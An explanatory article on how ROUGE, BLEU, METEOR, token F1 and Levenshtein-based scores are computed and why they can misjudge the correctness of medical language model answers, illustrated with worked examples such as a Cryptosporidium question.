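# Text-similarity metrics such as ROUGE and Levenshtein distance as measures of correctness in medical language model outputs

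## Scoring a medical answer against a reference

Text-similarity metrics score how alike two texts are. The best-known ones come from outside medicine. Researchers developed BLEU (Bilingual Evaluation Understudy) to evaluate machine translation and ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation) to evaluate automatic summaries. Both count the words and short runs of words that two texts share. The Levenshtein distance counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other.

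Large language models now answer medical questions, draft clinic notes and write X-ray reports, and someone has to check whether the text is correct. Free text has no answer key like that of a multiple-choice exam, so a common shortcut is to measure how closely the model's text resembles one good answer from a clinician. Studies then often report this resemblance as accuracy or quality, but a text can be wrong even if it resembles a good answer, or right even if it looks little like one.

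### Candidate, reference and metric

A metric compares the text being tested, called the candidate, with a reference answer, which a clinician has usually written or approved. Most metrics return a number between 0 and 1, where 1 is a perfect match, but raw Levenshtein distance is 0 for identical texts and increases as they differ. Word-overlap and edit-distance metrics use only these two texts, not the question, the patient record or an X-ray, so whatever medical authority the score has comes from the reference.

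Cardenal-Antolin, Fellay and colleagues (2025), in *HIVMedQA*, provide a convenient case. They turned HIV questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination into open questions and gave each an expert-validated answer. One of them concerns a patient with advanced HIV, chronic watery diarrhoea, dehydration and a history of travel. A stain of the stool shows oocysts, the egg-like stage of certain parasites, and the question is which organism is responsible. Here is the expert answer, with two invented candidates:

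- Reference answer: "Cryptosporidium parvum is the most likely causal organism"
- Correct short answer: "Cryptosporidium parvum"
- Wrong full sentence: "Giardia lamblia is the most likely causal organism"

Any doctor would mark the short answer correct and the sentence wrong, since *Giardia* is a different intestinal parasite from the one in the reference. But the wrong sentence differs from the reference only in the organism's name, while the short answer lacks most of the reference's words.

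An expert may write the reference for the purpose, but many studies use whatever the hospital already has on file, such as the discharge summary or the radiologist's original report, and they seldom check it. Bednarczyk, Reichenpfader and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models*, reviewed 30 studies. Twenty-five compared summaries with a reference, and only seven reported any validation of the references. *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2026) used a more careful method. Two radiologists looked at the images from 97 chest X-ray studies and scored each original report by the same rubric as the machine's, without assuming that the original was wholly correct.

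### Wording, meaning and clinical correctness

A reader could take a similarity score to measure wording, meaning, or clinical correctness. Two texts are similar in wording if they use the same words in the same order, and similar in meaning if one paraphrases the other. A candidate answer is clinically correct if it is medically true and safe to act on for the case, however it is worded.

In the *Cryptosporidium* example, similarity in wording does not match similarity in meaning. Similarity in meaning can also fail to match correctness, though this is easier to miss. If the reference is wrong, a candidate with the same meaning is also wrong. If a patient could take either of two drugs and the reference names the first, a candidate that names the second is correct despite its different meaning. McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language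 models in healthcare* that free text may have no single correct output.

Papers do not always distinguish between wording, meaning and clinical quality. Cardenal-Antolin's team called its word-overlap measure a "factuality" score, although the same paper gives examples of correct answers that score badly on it. Several newer studies are more careful. *ASCRIBE* (2026), on clinical notes in Thai, uses a version of ROUGE for wording, BLEURT (a model trained on human similarity ratings) for meaning, and language-model judges that the team validated against physicians for clinical quality. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) reports its ROUGE scores as "textual similarity" and uses a separate grader for coverage, accuracy and usability. *WILSON* (2026), a pathology study, states bluntly that the BLEU values "index lexical mimicry rather than diagnostic correctness".

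### Kinds of medical output

Researchers apply these metrics to very different texts. In a short answer, such as one that names an organism, only one or two words contain the medical content.

A worried patient's question can have many good long answers, and two of them may share few words. In *When Metrics Disagree*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapted Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, to medical conversation with 5,000 synthetic exchanges between patients and doctors. They then scored its replies with BLEU, ROUGE and a related metric, METEOR.

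Clinical notes and summaries contain dozens of facts, some more important than others. A discharge summary, for example, condenses a whole hospital stay. *Automated generation of discharge summaries* compared a model's summaries with the physicians' own. The average ROUGE-1, which counts shared words, was 0.25, and the average ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of adjacent words, was 0.06. About a quarter of the words therefore matched. The study left it to experienced clinicians to judge whether the summaries had missed anything important.

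A reference can also be made by correcting the model's output. In the pilot reported in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, software listened to the consultation and drafted a note, which the physician corrected to produce the reference. The score is one minus the number of word-level edits divided by the length of the final note, which makes it closely related to the Levenshtein measures. The 31 physicians produced 7,545 notes this way, though the vendor could supply note-level figures for only 960. Such a reference belongs to the right patient and is based on the draft being scored. But if a physician signs in a hurry and misses a mistake, it stays in both texts and the score counts it as a match.

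Radiology reports are the fourth kind, and a popular one, because hospital archives contain many images that already have a report. ROUGE and BLEU remain among the most common metrics for scoring these reports, according to *RadEval* (2025), a software framework for that task.

### Why researchers use the scores, and how often

The main attraction of word-overlap metrics is that they take less money and expert time than human rating. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Summarization Tasks in the Medical Domain*, Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2024) note that human rating requires people with clinical knowledge, training in the rubric, and more time for each rater added to even out individual bias. Sun and colleagues cited expense as their reason for not using large-scale expert rating. A word-overlap metric can easily score ten thousand answers on an ordinary computer, and it gives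 the same score for the same two texts every time. It needs no medical software or annotated data. A clinician has to write each reference, but only once, and the same reference can be used to score any number of models.

*Evaluating privacy leakages in LLM-driven ambient clinical documentation* uses ROUGE-1 for long notes on the grounds that notes usually state medications, findings and diagnoses in exact terms. ROUGE can also score a full note, while metrics based on language models often have to cut the text or split it up. These seem fair reasons to use ROUGE to check that the right terms appear, but weaker reasons to treat the score as a measure of correctness, because a drug's name matches whether the note starts the drug or stops it.

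Two reviews include counts. *Natural Language Generation in Healthcare* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers medical text generation in general, and a review by Bednarczyk's team covers clinical summaries.

| Review | Studies | ROUGE | BLEU | BERTScore | Human rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lyu and colleagues | 113 | 74 | 60 | 20 | 36 (rating scales) |
| Bednarczyk and colleagues | 30 | 24 | 8 | 7 | 20 (any kind) |

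BERTScore, in the fifth column, compares numerical representations of words instead of the words themselves. Ten of the 30 summarisation studies relied only on automatic scores. A third review, *Measuring the Quality of AI-Generated Clinical Notes*, found that ROUGE and BLEU were the dominant metrics across 37 studies of AI-written notes. The use of text-similarity metrics for diagnosis is less clear. *Large Language Models for Disease Diagnosis* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2024) puts automated evaluation at 66.8%, human assessment at 28.1% and grading by language models at 5.1%, but its "automated" category includes much more than text similarity.

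The literature in the two counted reviews ends in 2024. Grading by language models has spread since then, but the older metrics are still in use. *When Reasoning Hurts* (2026) tests frontier models on clinical notes and scores each note with the unweighted average of seven similarity metrics, five of which match words or characters and two of which compare numerical representations. Two language-model judges grade the same notes separately. The paper averages the metrics to reduce the influence of any single one, and averaging does this. But all seven measure resemblance to the same reference, so averaging does not remove an error that they share.

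### How researchers test a metric

Researchers can check whether resemblance tracks correctness on a given task. They ask clinicians to rate a set of candidates, for instance as right or wrong, on a scale from 1 to 5, or by counting errors. Then they run the metric on the same candidates and compare its scores with the clinicians' ratings. Tests like this came late to medicine. *An Investigation of Evaluation Metrics* (2023) identified only one earlier paper that had done this for clinical notes, using a single dataset of 57 mock consultations.

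Three statistics are commonly used to compare a metric's scores with clinicians' ratings. The Spearman correlation compares rank orders. It is 1 when the metric ranks the answers in the same order as the clinicians, 0 when the two orders are unrelated, and −1 when one reverses the other. Cohen's kappa is for categories such as "correct" and "incorrect". It divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, so two raters who agree on 80% of answers, where chance alone would give 50%, have a kappa of 0.6. The intraclass correlation is for numerical ratings and gives the share of their variation that comes from real differences between the answers, rather than from differences between raters or random error.

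McKinney and colleagues warn against confusing correlation with agreement. A metric that always returned a tenth of the clinician's mark would correlate perfectly with the clinician's marks but not agree with them. Rank correlation is the natural choice for raw ROUGE scores, since nobody expects a ROUGE score of 0.4 to equal a mark of 4 out of 5. But if a study counts every answer above a cut-off as correct, agreement matters more, and kappa is the better test.

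In radiology, researchers often validate a new metric by its Pearson correlation (how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line) with radiologists' annotations in one dataset, ReXVal. *ReEvalMed* (2025) argues that a high correlation there is not enough to show that a metric is clinically reliable. One reason is that a correlation summarises many reports at once, so a metric may do well on most of them while missing a rare and dangerous kind of error every time.

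Clinicians also disagree with each other, which limits what any such test can show. In *DischargeSim* (2025), a nurse and a physician independently chose the better of two simulated discharge conversations in each of 49 cases, and their choices agreed with a kappa of 0.715. An automatic judge reached 0.591 against the experts' preferences, which looks mediocre compared with a perfect 1 but rather good compared with the agreement between the two clinicians.

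The textbook model of measurement error gives a more exact ceiling. It treats each clinician's rating as the true quality plus independent error of the same size. If two clinicians' ratings correlate at 0.7, even a metric that measured true quality perfectly would correlate with either of them at only √0.7, or about 0.84. Averaging the two clinicians' ratings raises the ceiling to about 0.91. A low correlation is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how well the clinicians agree, because the metric may be poor or the ratings may be noisy. Four of the 20 studies with human rating in Bednarczyk's review reported agreement between raters. Of the 18 that gave a sample size, ten had clinicians rate 50 documents or fewer.

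### Single answers and whole models

A metric can agree with clinicians on individual answers or on whole models, and it is worth checking which one a paper means. In answer-level agreement, the metric gives the higher score to whichever of two replies clinicians judge better. In system-level agreement, the metric's average scores over a test set rank the models as clinicians would.

A similarity metric can rank two models correctly even when it misjudges individual answers, because chance differences in phrasing raise some scores and lower others. Over several hundred answers, much of this cancels out, so the better model may still come out ahead. Consistent differences in phrasing do not cancel out. If one model always gives only a name, such as "Cryptosporidium parvum", and another always writes a full sentence that echoes the question, the second has an advantage on every item, whether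 or not its answer is correct. A larger test set does not remove this advantage, but it makes the ranking look more reliable.

*Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge for clinical data summaries* reports average expert ratings and average automatic scores for summaries from six models. Ranking the models by relevance and by ROUGE-1 gives nearly the same order, with only second and third place swapped, for a Spearman correlation of 0.94. The correlation between completeness and ROUGE-1 is 0.77. These system-level correlations are high, but they rest on only six data points. The paper still concludes that the automatic metrics are poorly suited to its task, partly because no ideal summaries existed and the metrics had to compare each summary with the full source text.

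More often, a study has no clinicians' ranking to compare with the metric's. *ECG-LLM* (2025) scores free-text answers about electrocardiograms and ranks the models in nearly the same order on every similarity metric. A fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B comes first with a ROUGE-1 of 0.427, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 is fourth with 0.366. Fine-tuning on material from the field may have taught the model cardiology, the references' writing style, or both. Agreement among the metrics cannot separate these effects, because all of them measure resemblance to the references. In a similar case, Sun and colleagues' adapted model improved on every overlap score, but GPT-4, acting as judge, marginally preferred the original. No clinician rated the replies, so it remains unclear whether GPT-4 or the overlap scores were right.

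A developer choosing between two versions of a model needs the metric to be reliable only at the system level. A study that reports the percentage of correct answers by counting those whose similarity passes a cut-off needs it to be reliable at the answer level, because the study marks each answer as correct or incorrect.

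## How ROUGE and other word-overlap scores are computed

BLEU is the oldest of the common overlap scores. Kishore Papineni and three colleagues at IBM published it in 2002, on the principle that a machine translation is better the closer it is to a professional human one. They found that its scores correlated highly with people's judgements of the same translations. They intended BLEU for scoring whole test sets, not single sentences.

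Chin-Yew Lin of the University of Southern California introduced ROUGE two years later as a substitute for human evaluation, which could take over 3,000 hours for the Document Understanding Conference, a US contest for summarisation systems. In *Looking for a Few Good Metrics*, Lin (2004) tested ROUGE on that contest's records. The contest's human assessors had written their own summaries, then marked how much of each part of them a system's summary expressed. Lin checked whether systems' average ROUGE scores correlated with these coverage scores.

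For 100-word summaries of single documents, ROUGE-2 correlated with coverage at 0.84 in the 2001 data and 0.99 in the 2002 data. For 100-word summaries that combined several documents, ROUGE-1 had lower correlations, between 0.48 and 0.66 over three years of the contest. These are respectable results for ranking summarisation systems by how much of a reference they cover. But the coverage score did not penalise false statements, so the correlations do not show that ROUGE detects errors.

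### Shared words and bigrams: ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2

ROUGE-N counts the n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that two texts share. ROUGE-1 uses single words and ROUGE-2 uses bigrams. Call the number of matching n-grams m, the number in the candidate c and the number in the reference r. Then:

- precision = m / c, the share of the candidate that also occurs in the reference
- recall = m / r, the share of the reference that also occurs in the candidate
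- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which simplifies to 2m / (c + r)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it lies closer to the lower of the two. The number of matches for a repeated word is the smaller of its counts in the two texts. If the reference contains "Cryptosporidium" once, a candidate that consists of that word written eight times has one match.

Hou, Bert and colleagues (2025) illustrate the calculation in *Fine-tuning a local LLaMA-3 large language model*, a study of radiation oncology letters, using the reference "I love machine learning" and the candidate "I like machine learning very much". Three words match, since "love" and "like" count as different words, so recall is 3/4, precision is 3/6 and F1 is 0.6.

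In the *Cryptosporidium* example, the reference and the wrong sentence each have eight words. They share the six words "is the most likely causal organism", so precision and recall are both 6/8 and ROUGE-1 is 0.75. Five of the seven bigrams in each sentence match, so ROUGE-2 is 5/7, or 0.71.

The correct short answer has two words, and both match the reference, so its precision is 1, but its recall is 2/8 and its F1 is 0.40. Its single bigram matches one of the reference's seven, so its ROUGE-2 F1 is 0.25.

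### Words in the same order: ROUGE-L

ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come in between. The length of this list replaces m in the formulas above, and c and r are the lengths of the two texts in words.

A program finds the length of the longest common subsequence by working through the two texts one word at a time. L(i, j) is the length for the first i words of one text and the first j words of the other. If word i and word j are the same, L(i, j) = L(i−1, j−1) + 1. If not, L(i, j) is the larger of L(i−1, j) and L(i, j−1). The last value is the length for the full texts.

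The three versions of ROUGE differ in how much word order matters. Compare "start warfarin stop aspirin" with "start aspirin stop warfarin". All four words match, so ROUGE-1 is 1. No bigrams match, so ROUGE-2 is 0. The longest common subsequence has two words ("start" and "stop", for instance), so ROUGE-L is 0.5.

In the *Cryptosporidium* example, order makes no difference to ROUGE-L, because the matching words already stand in the same order:

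| Score | Candidate | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ROUGE-1 | Correct short answer | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| ROUGE-1 | Wrong full sentence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| ROUGE-2 | Correct short answer | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| ROUGE-2 | Wrong full sentence | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| ROUGE-L | Correct short answer | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| ROUGE-L | Wrong full sentence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

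The wrong sentence has the higher F1 on every version. Precision alone would rank the correct answer first, but it would also give the one-word answer "organism" a perfect score of 1.

ROUGE-2 seems to be weaker than ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L for very short texts. When Lin tested them on summaries of about ten words, ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L correlated with human coverage scores at 0.96 and 0.97, and ROUGE-2 at 0.75. Short texts have few bigrams, and changing one word in the middle of a sentence removes two of them.

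### BLEU and its brevity penalty

BLEU uses precision, not recall. The standard version calculates precision for single words and for runs of two, three and four words, then takes the geometric mean of the four values (the fourth root of their product).

Precision alone would favour very short candidates, so BLEU multiplies the result by a brevity penalty. The penalty is 1 if the candidate is at least as long as the reference and exp(1 − r/c) if it is shorter, where r and c are the lengths of the reference and the candidate in words.

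The wrong sentence has precisions of 6/8, 5/7, 4/6 and 3/5, with a geometric mean of 0.68. It is as long as the reference, so there is no length penalty.

The short answer has perfect precision for words and bigrams, but a two-word text contains no run of three or four words. Some programs return a BLEU of 0 in this case, and others substitute small values for the missing precisions, which is called smoothing. The score is close to 0 either way, because the brevity penalty, exp(1 − 8/2), limits it to about 0.05.

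For a test set, BLEU sums the matches and n-gram counts over all sentences before dividing, and it applies one brevity penalty based on the total length. A few sentences with no matching four-word sequence therefore lower the score only slightly. When BLEU is computed on a single sentence, the lack of such a match makes the product zero. Banerjee and Lavie (2005), in *METEOR*, give this as a reason why sentence-level BLEU scores can be meaningless.

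### METEOR

Banerjee and Lavie designed METEOR, also for machine translation, to correct several weaknesses of BLEU, above all its lack of recall. The program first pairs words in the candidate with words in the reference, with no word paired more than once. It starts with identical words, then pairs words with the same stem ("infection" and "infections"), then synonyms listed in WordNet, a general dictionary database of English, so "doctor" can match "physician". The 2005 version pairs only single words, so it cannot match "heart attack" with "myocardial infarction".

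The score combines precision P and recall R in a mean that puts most of the weight on recall:

Fmean = 10PR / (R + 9P)

A penalty for scattered matches follows. The program groups the matched words into chunks, which are runs that are adjacent in both texts, and uses as few chunks as possible:

penalty = 0.5 × (chunks / matched words)³

score = Fmean × (1 − penalty)

The wrong sentence has a precision and recall of 0.75, so its Fmean is also 0.75. Its six matched words form one chunk, so the penalty is about 0.002 and the METEOR score is still 0.75 after rounding. The short answer has an Fmean of 0.27 because its recall is only 0.25. Its two words form one chunk, so the penalty is 0.06 and the final score is 0.25. METEOR's extra weight on recall gives this correct answer a lower score than plain F1 does, although METEOR was meant to improve on F1 and did so for translations.

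### Token F1

Token F1 comes from question answering. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) contains more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia articles, each answered by a passage of text from the article. Researchers score answers by exact match, which requires the candidate to be identical to a reference answer, and by token F1, which gives partial credit by applying the F1 formula above to single words, regardless of order.

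This makes token F1 nearly the same as the F1 version of ROUGE-1, and the difference is in how the text is prepared. AllenNLP's *squad* module, which reproduces the official scoring functions, lowercases the text and removes punctuation, the articles "a", "an" and "the", and extra spaces. Without "the", the reference in the *Cryptosporidium* example has seven words. The wrong sentence matches five of seven and scores 0.71. The short answer scores 4/9, or 0.44.

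These clean-up rules are sensible for answers copied from Wikipedia, but some of them cause errors on medical text. "Hepatitis A" loses its "A" as though it were an article, so the answer "hepatitis" counts as an exact match. The program deletes the decimal point as punctuation, so "1.5 mg" becomes "15 mg", and an answer with ten times the right dose gets a perfect score. "HER2+" and "HER2-", the positive and negative results of a breast cancer test, both become "her2".

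### Settings that change the score

The name "ROUGE-1" leaves a lot open. Here is how the two candidates would score under different settings, all of which a paper could report as ROUGE-1:

| Setting | Correct short answer | Wrong full sentence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| F1 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Recall only | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Precision only | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| F1 without "is", "the" and "most" | 0.57 | 0.60 |
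| F1, candidate in lower case, program sensitive to case | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| F1, candidate ends in a full stop that stays attached | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| F1, better match of two references | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| F1, mean over two references | 0.70 | 0.38 |

The last two rows add a second reference, which is simply "Cryptosporidium parvum".

Lin's original ROUGE-N formula measured recall. This suited the contest, where every system had to write to a fixed length, such as 100 words. A language model has no such limit and can raise its recall by writing more, which is a good reason to use F1 instead. Hou and colleagues report recall, precision and F1 separately, so readers can see whether a model's summaries are too long or miss content.

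Removing function words such as "is" and "the" gives the two candidates almost the same score, because half of the wrong sentence's matches are such words. It can also greatly improve ROUGE's agreement with human judgments. For the 2001 multi-document summaries, it raised the correlation between Lin's ROUGE-1 scores and human coverage scores from 0.48 to 0.86. For the 2002 single-document summaries, the correlation was already 0.98 and barely changed.

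Stemming removes word endings, so that "organisms" matches "organism". It has no effect on the two candidates here, and it made little difference in most of Lin's data. Stemming is off by default in TorchMetrics, a widely available software package, but users can switch it on, according to the package's *ROUGE Score* documentation. They can also supply their own rules for cleaning the text and splitting it into words.

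Splitting is a bigger problem in languages such as Chinese and Thai, which don't put spaces between words. The package's default rule keeps only unaccented Latin letters and digits, so a Chinese answer comes out empty and scores 0 unless the user replaces the rule. The replacement can split the text into words or into single characters. In Chinese, *Cryptosporidium* is 隐孢子虫 and *Giardia* is 贾第虫. An answer that names one parasite when the other is correct scores 0 if the text is split into words, but gets an F1 of 0.29 if it is split into characters, because both names contain 虫 ("bug" or "worm").

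With several references, a program can take the best match, average the scores, or pool the counts. SQuAD's official script, METEOR and the TorchMetrics default all take the best match. Lin's formula pools the counts by adding up the matches over all the references and dividing by the total number of n-grams in them. In the example with two references, the best match and the mean both rank the correct answer first, but pooling ranks the wrong sentence first, with a recall of 6/10 against 4/10 for the correct answer.

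Using the score from the best-matching reference seems natural when each reference is a complete and acceptable answer, since a candidate needs to agree with only one of them. The choice is less clear for summaries. *ROUGE Metric*, a guide from Galileo, which sells evaluation software, recommends the mean when there are many references, citing a 2025 study by Casola and colleagues. Medical test sets usually have one reference per item, but according to the guide, the same study found that ROUGE needs five to ten to be as stable as BERTScore is with one.

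### Comparing figures across papers

If two papers report ROUGE-1 scores of 0.35 and 0.40 for different models, the second model is not necessarily better, even on the same questions, because changing a setting can move a score by much more than 0.05, as the table shows. Scores also depend on the references. A discharge summary can be worded in far more ways than a short answer about an electrocardiogram, so a lower ROUGE-1 on the summaries is very weak evidence that the models did worse on them.

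Few papers give enough detail to show how they computed their ROUGE scores. Galileo's guide cites Grusky's *Rogue Scores* (2023), an audit of 2,834 papers that used ROUGE. Only 5% listed their settings. Of the papers that named a ROUGE software package, 76% named one with scoring errors. Most of the audited papers were not medical, but medical researchers use much of the same software.

METEOR scores also depend on the version used. Denkowski and Lavie (2011) describe version 1.3, which cleans text differently, matches paraphrases as well as single words, and distinguishes content words from function words. Its scores are not on the same scale as those from the 2005 formula.

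Comparisons within one study are safer if the same program scored every model against the same references, but the ranking may still depend on the settings. In general summarisation research, repeating an earlier evaluation with a better-performing version of ROUGE changed the conclusions about which systems were best. A careful medical study would name the package, its version and the settings, and check whether its ranking stays the same when it uses F1 instead of recall or removes function words.

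### Why averages over many texts did better

Lin also measured how the agreement between ROUGE and human scores depends on the number of documents. He took the 2001 summaries of single documents, averaged each system's ROUGE-1 and human coverage scores over samples of different sizes, and calculated the correlation across systems. The correlation was 0.02 with one document and 0.83 with 136. Using three references instead of one raised the correlation at 136 documents only to 0.84.

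A simple model reproduces this rise fairly well. Suppose that a system's score on one document is its true quality plus random noise, and that ROUGE-1 and the human scores are equally noisy. Averaging over n documents divides the variance of the noise by n. The expected correlation between the two averages is then n / (n + k), where k is the variance of the noise on one document divided by the variance in true quality between systems. A k of 21 fits Lin's figures:

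| Documents | Correlation Lin measured | n / (n + 21) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 16 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 31 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 66 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| 136 | 0.83 | 0.87 |

On this reading, the noise on a single document was about 21 times as large as the differences between systems. This noise includes everything that varies from one document to the next, such as whether a system happened to pick the same words as the assessor. The measured correlation ends slightly below the model's prediction, perhaps because ROUGE and the assessors also disagreed in consistent ways that averaging does not remove.

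Banerjee and Lavie found a similar gap in translation. In their Chinese-to-English data, two judges had rated 920 sentences from each of seven systems for accuracy and fluency. The authors calculated the correlation with these ratings across whole systems, and then across single sentences within each system:

| Score | Across seven systems | Across single sentences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Precision | 0.752 | 0.286 |
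| Recall | 0.941 | 0.320 |
| Fmean | 0.952 | 0.327 |
| METEOR | 0.964 | 0.331 |

The figures for whole systems rest on only seven points, so the differences between the better scores in that column may be chance. The drop from the first column to the second is much too large to be chance. Some of it comes from the judges, who often disagreed about individual sentences. When Banerjee and Lavie adjusted the ratings for differences between judges, METEOR's sentence-level correlation rose from 0.331 to 0.365. Even then, METEOR accounted for only about 13% of the variation in the ratings of single sentences.

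## How Levenshtein distance is computed

The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions, usually of single characters, that turns one into the other. The misspelling "amoxicilin" is one edit from "amoxicillin" because it is missing one "l". Most overlap scores compare whole words, so they give the misspelling no credit.

The Soviet mathematician Vladimir Levenshtein defined Levenshtein distance in a 1965 paper on error-correcting codes, which was published in English in 1966. Berger, Waterman and Yu (2020), in *Levenshtein Distance, Sequence Comparison and Biological Database Search*, trace the idea to Richard Hamming, who compared strings of equal length by counting the positions where they differ. Levenshtein also counted insertions and deletions, to cover symbols lost or added in transmission. His measure gives every symbol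 equal weight, which is less suitable for prescriptions than for strings of 0s and 1s.

### Filling in the table

Between 1968 and 1975, several researchers independently found an efficient way to compute such distances. Wagner and Fischer (1974), in *The String-to-String Correction Problem*, gave the version that became standard. Let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i characters of one text and the first j characters of the other. Turning i characters into an empty text takes i deletions, so D(i, 0) = i, and for the same reason D(0, j) = j. Every other value is the smallest of three numbers:

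- D(i−1, j) + 1, which deletes character i of the first text
- D(i, j−1) + 1, which inserts character j of the second text
- D(i−1, j−1) + 1, which substitutes one character for the other, or just D(i−1, j−1) if the two characters are the same

Here is the full table for turning "5 mg" into "50 mg":

| | (empty) | 5 | 0 | space | m | g |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (empty) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
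| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| space | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| m | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| g | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The two 5s match, so that cell copies the 0 diagonally above it. Moving one cell to the right inserts the "0" and costs 1. The space, the "m" and the "g" then match in turn, and each copies the 1 down the diagonal to the bottom right corner, which holds the distance. The running time is proportional to the product of the two lengths. Comparing two 2,000-character notes requires a table of four million cells, which a computer can fill quickly.

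### From distance to similarity

One edit changes a larger share of a four-character text than of a discharge summary, so most studies divide the distance by text length. The normalised Levenshtein similarity is one minus the ratio of the distance to the length of the longer text. If the reference is "5 mg", the output "50 mg" scores 1 − 1/5 = 0.80, although the dose is ten times too high. "5 milligrams", which is the right dose with the unit spelled out, scores 0.33.

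In the *Cryptosporidium* example, the reference has 57 characters, counting spaces, and the correct short answer has 22. Turning the reference into the short answer takes 35 deletions, so the similarity is 1 − 35/57, or 0.39. No 22-character answer could score higher against this reference, because the difference in length alone requires 35 edits.

The wrong sentence shares its last 35 characters with the reference, so all the edits fall in the organism's name. The two names have a few characters in the same order ("r", "d", "i", the space and "a"), and keeping these reduces the distance to 18. The similarity is therefore 1 − 18/57, or 0.68, compared with 0.61 if all 22 characters of "Cryptosporidium parvum" were replaced or deleted.

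The same algorithm works on words. The short answer then needs six deletions out of eight words and scores 0.25, while the wrong sentence needs two substitutions and scores 0.75.

Dividing by the longer text is only one option. The character-level similarities change a good deal with other divisors:

| Divisor | Correct short answer | Wrong full sentence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length of the longer text | 0.39 | 0.68 |
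| Length of the shorter text | −0.59 | 0.64 |
| Sum of both lengths | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Sum of both lengths, with a substitution counted as two edits | 0.56 | 0.77 |

The wrong sentence scores higher in every row, but the choice of divisor can still change whether a study counts an answer as correct. With a cut-off of 0.5, the short answer fails in the top row and passes in the bottom two. Reporting "Levenshtein similarity" without a formula is therefore about as incomplete as reporting "ROUGE-1" without its settings.

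The measure in the bottom row is closely related to ROUGE-L, covered in the previous section. Wagner and Fischer showed that if a substitution counts as two edits, the distance equals the sum of the two lengths minus twice the length of the longest common subsequence. Computing this distance over words and dividing it by the sum of the lengths gives one minus the F1 version of ROUGE-L.

Dividing by length can also break the triangle inequality, which holds for raw Levenshtein distance and requires that the distance between two texts never exceed the sum of their distances to a third. If the divisor is the length of the longer text, "ab" is 1/3 away from "aba" and "aba" is 1/3 away from "ba", but "ab" is 1 away from "ba". In 1993 Marzal and Vidal proposed dividing by the number of steps in the edit path, including matches. *The Normalized Edit Distance with Uniform Operation Costs is a Metric*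 (2022) proves that this version satisfies the triangle inequality when all edits cost the same. The triangle inequality matters for searching or clustering large sets of records, but hardly at all for scoring one answer against one reference.

### Matching names that differ in spelling

Medical databases contain many variants of the same name. In *MedWER*, Behling (2026) found "amoxiciln" and "acetaminop" in a Canadian province's file of drug benefits, the second cut short because the field could not hold "acetaminophen". An exact comparison would treat both as unknown drugs. A tolerant comparison accepts any name whose similarity to a known name reaches some cut-off. At a cut-off of 0.80, "amoxiciln" passes with a similarity of 0.82 to "amoxicillin", but "acetaminop" fails with 0.77. Programs can compare diagnoses or the field names in a form the same way.

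Dhiman, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Feasibility Evaluation of an Edge AI as Medical Device System*, used this method to check transcripts of breast cancer team meetings. They took clinically relevant phrases, including diagnostic and treatment terms, from the correct transcript and split the automatic transcript into runs of one to six words. They then searched those runs for each phrase, once requiring an exact match and once requiring a Levenshtein similarity of at least 80%, and calculated the share of phrases found.

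An 80% cut-off can match terms that differ in meaning as well as misspellings. "Grade 2" has a similarity of 0.86 to "grade 1", and "18 mm" has exactly 0.80 to "8 mm", so either would count as a match if the list contained such phrases. "HER2 positive" and "HER2 negative" fall below the cut-off, at 0.69. The paper warns about confusing "hypothyroidism" with "hyperthyroidism", but that pair scores 0.87. Tolerant matching seems safer when a program looks up the closest entry in a complete list of terms, because a correctly spelled "hyperthyroidism" then matches its own entry first.

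### Word error rate in clinical speech recognition

Speech recognition researchers use the word-level distance under the name word error rate, or WER. It divides the edits by the number of words in the reference transcript:

WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the reference

A lower WER is better, and the rate can exceed 100% if the system inserts many words. If scored as transcripts of the *Cryptosporidium* reference, the correct short answer would have a WER of 75% and the wrong sentence 25%.

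Dhiman's team also reported word information lost, which is one minus the product of the share of reference words that the system got right and the share of the system's own words that are right. It accounts for extra words more evenly than WER does. The short answer still scores worse than the wrong sentence, losing 75% against 44%.

Schuster, Trögele and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking von ASR-Modellen im deutschen medizinischen Kontext*, tested 29 speech recognisers on simulated German doctor-patient conversations. The best had error rates below 3% in some cases, while others did much worse, especially on medical terms and dialect.

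The distance also depends on the clean-up rules. Behling's software converts "five hundred" to "500" in both transcripts, so that difference adds no error, but it treats "mg" and "milligrams" as different words, so it counts those as an error.

A system can have a low WER and still get many medical terms wrong, because few words in a consultation are medical terms. In PriMock57, a public set of 57 mock primary-care consultations, the medical terms on Behling's list make up 2.7% of the words. A system that got all of those terms wrong and every other word right would have a WER of about 3%.

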